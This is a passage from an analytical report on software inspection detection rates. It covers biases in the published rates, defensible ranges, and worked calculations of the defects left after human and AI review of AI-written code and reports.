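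| Present | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Found by inspectors | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Found later | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Never found | 0 | 28 | 28 |

Even if testers and users find every defect that causes frequent trouble, the calculated rate is 60 out of 72, or 83 percent. Aetna's rate could have been inflated this way. Counting only the frequent defects would give 18 out of 30, the correct 60 percent. The restricted rate of 19 percent from Hewlett-Packard's COBOL project is based on a similar rule, so it may be more accurate for the defects that matter to users than its position at the bottom of Briand's range suggests.

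Most of those 28 rare defects will never cause anyone trouble, but they still make the published rate an inaccurate measure of how well inspectors read. They also matter in software where a single rare failure is serious.

### What counts as a defect

Mäntylä and Lassenius found three definitions of "defect" in the literature on code review. The narrowest covers only code that makes the system fail or gives unsatisfactory results when run. The next covers any incorrect code, even if it never causes a failure. The broadest covers any departure from quality, and one programming guide counts every change a programmer makes to the program as a defect.

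Measured rates depend partly on whether a study counts defects that don't affect what the program does. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius classified what reviewers reported in nine code reviews at a company that makes engineering software and in 23 reviews by students. The company kept no detailed list of defects, so Mäntylä sat in on and recorded its review meetings. Leaving out false alarms, 77 percent of the defects in the company's reviews and 85 percent in the students' didn't affect what the program did. They were problems such as misleading names, missing comments and duplicated code, which make a program harder to understand or change.

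Most of the issues that teams at AT&T recorded also concerned readability or style. Don O'Neill reported that 85 percent of the defects found in more than 3,000 inspections don't affect execution, though Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that his report describes its methods only vaguely.

As with Hewlett-Packard's two rates, counting problems that testers can't find raises the inspection's detection rate. Suppose a review at the company finds 100 defects, 23 of which affect how the program runs, and testers then find another 23 of that kind. The review's detection rate is 50 percent (23 of 46) if the analyst counts only those defects and 81 percent (100 of 123) if the analyst counts everything. With the students' proportions, the rate would rise from 50 to 87 percent.

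The same effect can occur in design inspections. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an industrial study in which only 17 percent of the faults found in document inspections would have carried over into the code. This may partly explain IBM Rochester's rates of 80 and 88 percent for design documents, but nobody has published the mix of defects those rates include.

These proportions probably overstate the effect for a formal inspection, because the programmers in both groups had already tested their code. Fagan's inspectors saw code that had only just compiled, and about half of what they found was logic and design errors. Collofello and Woodfield's 64 percent is also well below 81 percent, so their project probably counted few minor problems, unless its inspections were poor.

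The measured rate can also depend on how severe the defects are. In earlier work, Wagner and colleagues tested three tools that search Java code for faults without running it. The tools found 81 percent of the known defects but only 22 percent of the most severe ones. These figures are for tools, and most studies of human reviewers don't break down their results by severity.

### Whether earlier checks took the easy defects

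Each check removes the defects that are easiest to find, so the defects left for the next check are harder to find. Briand and colleagues list this as one reason published rates vary, since some inspections were the first check on the material and others came after several.

In Vienna, the teams' rate was about a fifth lower in the second inspection than in the first. The drop is larger in the example of 50 easy and 50 hard defects, from 50 percent to 32 percent. The first reader finds 50 of the 100 defects, and a second, equally good reader finds 16 of the remaining 50.

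In the company records, rates don't consistently fall from one inspection stage to the next. IBM Rochester's rates fall from 88 percent for specifications to 80 for pseudocode and 60 for source code, the order in which teams would normally inspect them. But Collofello and Woodfield's rates rise from 54 percent for design to 64 for code, and Grady's averages rise from 55 to 60. Code inspections also cover defects that the coders have just introduced, some of them easy to find, which may hide a decline.

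The order of checks can change a measured rate by perhaps 10 or 15 percentage points. The effect is largest when teams test before they inspect, as the Korean teams did.

### Which companies publish

Companies whose inspections went badly are probably missing from much of the published data. Briand and colleagues tested how much this gap would affect their benchmark, which sorts projects into five levels by the share of defect-detection costs that inspections save. They lowered the minimum detection rate step by step, simulated 2,000 inspections each time, and checked how many stayed at the same level. At least 75 percent did as long as the minimum fell by no more than 15 percent, apparently of the range between the lowest and highest rates. For design inspections, that would lower the minimum from 25 to about 16 percent.

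They thought the literature would have to be "quite biased" to exceed that limit, but called it an open question. The test is also fairly weak, because lowering one corner of the triangle by 9 points reduces its average by only 3 and leaves the most likely rate at 57 percent. If many poor performers are missing from the literature, the most likely rate is too high as well. For instance, if companies that publish average 60 percent and three times as many companies that don't publish average 40, the true average is 45.

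Nobody knows the real proportions of high and low results. Low results are sometimes published, including Hewlett-Packard's 19 percent and the two companies for which Fagan reported only "over 50 percent". Jones admitted that his data came from a few leading companies. JPL left out 11 reports from teams that had broken basic rules, which makes sense for studying the method but means that the remaining records describe inspections done properly.

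### The gap between companies and experiments

Teams in experiments found between 38 and 46 percent of the defects on average, while Collofello and Woodfield reported 54 and 64 percent for single inspections. Defects that nobody found could account for the whole gap. If testers and users found only half of the defects the inspectors missed, the true rates would be 37 and 47 percent, almost the same as the range in the experiments.

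That assumption isn't extreme, because testing on the project found 38 percent of the defects that reached it, and users would need to have found only about a fifth of the rest. But if 38 percent was the average for each of three stages of testing, the true rates would be about 47 and 57 percent, and part of the gap would remain.

The rest of the gap could be a real difference in performance, since a company's inspectors know the system and can question the program's author. But the experiments used short programs, which should have helped their inspectors. Boehm and Basili name the size and complexity of the system as one factor. Another is how many of its defects are easier to find by running it, such as errors in timing between processes.

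Reading speed could also affect the rates. The experts Wagner cites recommend about one 300-word page an hour, but he notes that the effect of reading faster or slower is not well understood. Few published rates are reported with a reading speed, so they don't show how much of the spread reading speed explains.

To separate these causes, researchers would need formal inspection teams, with their usual roles and preparation, to inspect company code whose defects the researchers already knew. None of the published studies did this, so both explanations remain possible.

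### Ranges that the evidence supports

The ranges below are for the share of all defects that inspectors find, counting defects that nobody discovered later as missed. For a single formal inspection, the lower limit is based on the assumption that later checks found about three quarters of what the inspectors missed, and the upper limit is based on Collofello and Woodfield's unadjusted figure of 64 percent. The range for design and code inspections combined follows from the range for a single inspection if half of the defects arise in coding. The range for one reader starts low because AT&T's reviewers, who worked on real code, probably each found less than a quarter of the defects before the meeting.

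| Level of review | How the analyst got the total | Cases | Published averages | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained reader | Known in advance | Basili and Selby | 33–60% | 25–60% |
| One inspection by a small or inexperienced team | Known in advance | Myers, the Korean teams, Vienna | 38–46% | 35–50% |
| Two inspections of the same document | Known in advance | Vienna | 65–67% | 55–70% |
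| One formal inspection at a company | Defects found later | Collofello and Woodfield, Bull HN, Hewlett-Packard, AT&T, IBM Rochester | 54–88%, and 19% for testable defects only | 45–65% |
| Design and code inspections combined | Defects found later | Fagan, ICL, Cardiac Pacemakers | "Over 50" to 93% | 55–75% |
| One or more inspections | Estimated from program size or an assumed rate | Weller's later figures, Brunskill and Samuel | 50–70% | None, because the rate depends on the assumption |
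| One formal inspection, industry average | Not explained | Jones in 2011 | 85–87% | None |

These ranges describe what an organisation should expect on average from people it hasn't yet measured. A very good team can exceed them, as the best Korean team did with 81 percent, and a poor one can fall far below them.

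## How many defects remain after review: worked calculations

The number of defects a review leaves depends on how many the item contained and on the detection rate. If an item contains *N* defects and a review finds a share *e* of them, then:

remaining = *N* × (1 − *e*)

A review with a rate of 60 percent leaves 40 of 100 defects. When several checks follow one another, each leaves its own share of the defects that reach it, so the shares multiply:

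remaining = *N* × (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × …

A 60 percent inspection followed by a 40 percent test leaves 100 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 24.

Bad fixes raise the result. If a share *b* of repairs introduces a new defect, the formula for one review becomes:

remaining = *N* × (1 − *e* + *e* × *b*)

If *b* is 7 percent, repairing 60 defects creates about 4 new ones, so 44 remain instead of 40. The review can't catch those 4 because the repairs that create them are made after it ends.

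More defects also remain when different checks miss the same ones. Wagner's model accounts for this by multiplying the chances of a miss for each defect separately, then adding the products. Nobody knows those chances for every defect in a real program, so planners usually multiply average rates and get a number that is too low.

### Jones's two examples, corrected

In his 2011 article, Jones works through two series of checks, each on an application of 1,000 function points. In the first, the application starts with 5,000 defects and goes through four kinds of testing with no inspection. He assumes that 7 percent of repairs are bad fixes.

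| Step | Detection rate | Remaining, Jones | Remaining, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unit test | 38% | 2,967 | 3,233 |
| Function test | 40% | 1,780 | 2,030 |
| Regression test | 35% | 1,114 | 1,369 |
| System test | 42% | 613 | 835 |

Unit testing finds 1,900 defects and leaves 3,100. The 133 bad fixes should raise the total remaining to 3,233, but Jones subtracts them. He also subtracts the bad fixes after the regression and system tests, and leaves them out after the function test. His final count of 613 is lower than the 701 defects that would remain if programmers never made a bad fix.

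In the second example, the team inspects the design and code first, with a combined detection rate of 85 percent. It also uses the Team Software Process, a method for organising development teams. Jones assumes that this lowers the starting number of defects to 4,500 and the bad-fix rate to 3.5 percent, and that the tests work better.

| Step | Detection rate | Remaining, Jones | Remaining, corrected |
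|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Design and code inspections | 85% | 809 | 809 |
| Unit test | 42% | 457 | 481 |
| Function test | 45% | 251 | 272 |
| Regression test | 40% | 147 | 167 |
| System test | 47% | 76 | 91 |

This time he adds the bad fixes correctly after the inspections, then goes back to subtracting or ignoring them.

He also miscalculates the removal efficiencies, which he reports as 85.32 and 98.33 percent. He divides the delivered defects by the removed ones and subtracts the result from 100 percent, but by his own definition he should divide the removed defects by the total of removed and delivered defects. That gives 87.2 and 98.4 percent on his counts, and 84.3 and 98.0 percent on the corrected counts. In the first example, the errors from the wrong counts and the wrong formula nearly cancel, so the correct percentage is only one point lower than the one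 he reports, even though customers receive 36 percent more defects than he says.

The two examples differ in four ways, so inspection alone doesn't explain the drop from 835 defects to 91. Adding only the 85 percent inspection to the first example leaves 175 defects. The smaller starting number of defects, better tests and lower bad-fix rate account for the rest of the drop.

The result also depends heavily on the 85 percent. The published evidence supports 55 to 75 percent for design and code inspections together, which would leave about 140 to 240 defects in the second application when it reaches customers. Even these totals hold only if the four tests and the inspections miss different defects.

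### How many defects AI-written code contains

Applying the formulas to AI output requires a value for *N*, which nobody has measured well. The recent studies that report a defect density for AI-written code count static analysis warnings, which aren't confirmed defects.

For *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five AI models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks and ran the programs through SonarQube, a tool made by their employer, Sonar. It reported 19 to 32 issues per KLOC, depending on the model. About nine in ten were "code smells", flaws such as redundant code that make a program harder to maintain but don't make it fail. Only 1.14 to 2.05 issues per KLOC were bugs.

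That is probably well below the true number. A tool can flag a suspicious pattern, but it usually can't detect when a calculation is wrong for the task. On the problems that came with tests, 23 to 40 percent of the models' solutions failed. The models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that programmers' comments credit to an AI tool with code of similar length from the same public projects, written before AI first appeared there. The tool CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per KLOC in the AI code and 13.56 in the human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost the same (0.514 and 0.52). Nearly half of the alerts in the AI code concerned unused or ineffective code. Programmers had selected and edited the AI code before keeping it, so its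 figures are for code that had already been through some checking.

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code has more defects than human code:

- Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed pull requests after merging. Within the same projects, AI agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).
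- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* traces bug fixes back to the changes that caused them, and slightly fewer of the agents' changes were to blame.
- CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, reported 10.83 findings per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human one, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*. These are automated findings, and a count per pull request also rises with its length.

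The calculations below therefore assume 10 defects per KLOC. This is above the bug densities from Sonar's tool and below the 30 coding defects per KLOC that Weller suggested as a starting value for human programmers. It is close to Mao's 10.04 only by coincidence, since most of the alerts in that figure wouldn't count as defects here. Halving the results gives the values for 5 defects per KLOC.

Multiplying a density by the length of the change is a reasonable way to estimate *N*. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026, *Beyond Bug Fixes*) compared the issues that five AI agents introduced and found that most of the differences between the agents disappeared after adjusting for the number of lines changed.

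### A 2,000-line change

At 10 defects per KLOC, an AI-written change of 2,000 lines contains 20 defects. Three detection rates cover most cases a manager might face. Thirty percent is a guess for a quick review by one person, 60 percent is near the top of the range for a single formal inspection, and 85 percent is Jones's average for such an inspection.

| Detection rate | Found | Remaining | Remaining, with 7% bad fixes | Chance of finding all 20 |
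|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 14 | 14.4 | Practically none |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 8.8 | About 1 in 27,000 |
| 85% | 17 | 3 | 4.2 | About 4% |

The last column is the detection rate raised to the power of the number of defects. At 85 percent, the chance of finding all 20 defects is 0.85²⁰, or 0.039. To have an even chance of finding all 20, a team would need a rate of about 97 percent, the highest Jones lists for any inspection. A careful review of a long change is therefore likely to miss at least one defect.

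The 8 remaining defects are an average. If the team finds or misses each defect independently, between 4 and 12 remain in about 96 percent of cases. Real results vary more, because teams tend to find or miss related defects together and some teams are much better than others.

The 60 percent figure also depends on the team doing a formal inspection. At Fagan's 100 to 150 statements an hour, a team needs 13 to 20 hours of meetings to inspect 2,000 statements, or 7 to 10 two-hour sessions, plus each member's preparation time. An estimate for a change approved after an hour's reading should use a much lower percentage.

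Reviewers probably find a smaller share of defects in longer changes, even when they try to be thorough. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each with a known bug. The odds of finding the bug fell by about 40 percent for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. The median change was 189 lines, so a 2,000-line change is roughly ten times the typical size. The result concerns AI reviewers, but they tested for it because earlier research had found the same problem in people.

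Bad fixes matter more as the detection rate rises. At a detection rate of 30 percent, they add 3 percent to the defects left over, but at 85 percent they add 40 percent, because there are more repairs and fewer of the original defects remain.

The 7 percent rate may not apply when an AI makes the repairs. Cynthia and colleagues ran SonarQube on 1,210 bug fixes that AI agents had written and people had merged, and found 48 new bugs, or about 4 per 100 fixes. The true rate is probably higher, because SonarQube detects only some kinds of bug. However, 17 of the 48 came from 15 changes by one agent.

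Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, report a more worrying result for agents that review and repair their own work. They collected 212 past changes that had introduced a defect which a later change fixed, and asked agents to do the original task without mentioning the defect. After self-review, the share of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the task and avoided the defect rose from 18 to 24 percent, but the share of its solutions that passed the original task's tests fell from 84 to 70 percent. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the share that did the task and avoided the defect rose from 25 to 36 percent, while the share that passed the original tests fell from 78 to 68 percent. These figures don't give a bad-fix rate because nobody counted the repairs, but they do suggest rerunning the tests after an agent has corrected its own work.

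### A report with 200 claims

The same arithmetic works for a long AI-written report if a wrong claim counts as a defect. Suppose the report makes 200 claims and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who finds 60 percent of the wrong claims leaves 4, and one who finds 30 percent leaves 7. At 45 percent, the rate of the Vienna students reading a requirements document for the first time, between 5 and 6 remain.

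Four wrong claims in 200 is 2 percent, but people rarely rely on a single claim. A reader who uses 20 of them, chosen at random, has about a 35 percent chance of relying on at least one wrong claim. Without the review, the chance would have been 66 percent. The review removes 60 percent of the errors but nearly halves this reader's risk.

The 60 percent rate depends on the reviewer checking the claims against their sources, because someone reading only for consistency would miss a plausible but wrong date or figure.

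### Working back from the number found

A manager can also run the formula backwards, as Fagan did, to estimate what remains from what the review found. Suppose a reviewer of the 2,000-line change finds 12 defects:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total | Implied remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 28 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 85% | 14 | 2 |

The reviewer's list is the same in all three rows, so a manager can't tell from it whether the change is nearly clean or still has 28 defects. The manager can't tell from the defect density either, because 40 defects in 2,000 lines is 20 per KLOC, well within Weller's range of 4 to 200.

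Finding nothing is informative only if the defect density is reasonably high. If a change contains 20 defects and the reviewer's detection rate is 30 percent, the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 1,000, so an approval without comments would suggest that nobody read the code properly. If the change contains only 2 defects, the chance of finding none is 49 percent.

Waiting for defects to show up is a slow way to learn how many remain. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of AI agents' merged pull requests received a confirmed fix within 30 days, which leaves out any defects found later. In the cases that Patel and colleagues collected, the median time between introducing a defect and repairing it was 88 days, so a company that stopped counting after a month would have missed more than half of them.

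A quicker method is to have a second person review part of the change separately and apply capture-recapture to the two lists of defects. This usually underestimates how many remain.

### Two reviews and the defects both miss

If two reviews each find 60 percent of the defects and their misses are independent, they leave 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the defects. In the example with 20 defects, about 3 remain. More remain if the two reviews tend to miss the same defects.

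Suppose each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding any easy defect and a 30 percent chance of finding any hard one. If half of the defects are easy and half are hard, each reviewer still finds 60 percent on average.

| Reviews at 60% | Remaining if misses are independent | Remaining if half are easy and half hard | Remaining if all reviews miss the same defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% | 40% |
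| Two | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| Three | 6% | 17% | 40% |

With a mix of easy and hard defects, nearly three times as many remain after three reviews as the independence assumption predicts, and almost all of them are hard. A fourth reader of the same kind would mostly be looking for defects that such readers rarely find.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the bugs caught by human reviewers overlapped with those caught by an AI. They built their test from 1,000 changes, half with a bug that a human reviewer had caught before merging and half with a bug found only afterwards. The 50 percent caught by people therefore reflects the test's design and isn't a detection rate for human review. Claude Opus 5, the best AI reviewer, named 71.9 percent of the bugs among its first five findings. Together, it and the human reviewers caught 82.1 percent, compared with the roughly 86 percent expected if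 their misses had been independent.

The AI found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, so the bugs people missed were somewhat harder for the AI to find too. If two reviews that each find 60 percent of defects overlapped to the same degree, they would leave about 20 percent of defects, instead of the 16 percent that would remain if the reviews were independent.

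Two AI reviewers probably miss more of the same defects than a person and an AI do. *PROBE* (2026) sorts the bugs that several coding agents found into 33 types. The mix of types was similar across agents but quite different from the mix that human maintainers had fixed. The agents leaned towards logical errors with subtly wrong results, and the maintainers towards visible failures and behaviour that didn't match its description. Similar types don't prove that the agents overlook the same individual bugs, but they make a second AI a less promising addition than a person.

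### Which inputs matter most

In a forecast made before the review, defect density matters most because it is the least certain input. The table changes one input at a time, starting from 20 defects and one review that catches 60 percent of them, which leaves 8.

| Input | Range tried | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 4 to 30 per KLOC | 3 to 24 |
| Detection rate | 65% down to 45% | 7 to 11 |
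| Bad fixes | 0 to 7% of repairs | 8 to 9 |
| A second 60% review | Independent misses, or half easy and half hard | 3 to 5 |

After the review, the number of defects found replaces the density in the calculation, and the detection rate becomes the main source of error. Finding 12 defects implies that 6 remain if the detection rate is 65 percent, 15 if it is 45 percent, and 28 if it is 30 percent, as in a light review.

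Severity can matter more than any of these, because 8 misleading comments do far less harm than one fault that corrupts customers' records. In Jones's examples, about 18 percent of the delivered defects are of high severity (110 of 613 and 14 of 76). At that rate, one or two of the 8 remaining defects would be serious. Other sources give very different shares. SonarQube gave its highest severity rating, "blocker", to 7 to 14 percent of the bugs in Sabra and colleagues' Java programs, but to 41 of the 48 that Cynthia and colleagues found in Python fixes.

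The detection rate may also differ for serious defects. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught severe bugs more easily than minor ones, and that people did better than the AI on maintainability problems but worse on severe bugs. Suppose 4 of the 20 defects are serious and the review finds 12 defects in all. If it finds 85 percent of the serious ones, an average of 0.6 remain. If it finds 30 percent, an average of 2.8 remain. Either way, 8 defects remain in total, so a company that cares about serious defects needs a separate detection rate for them.
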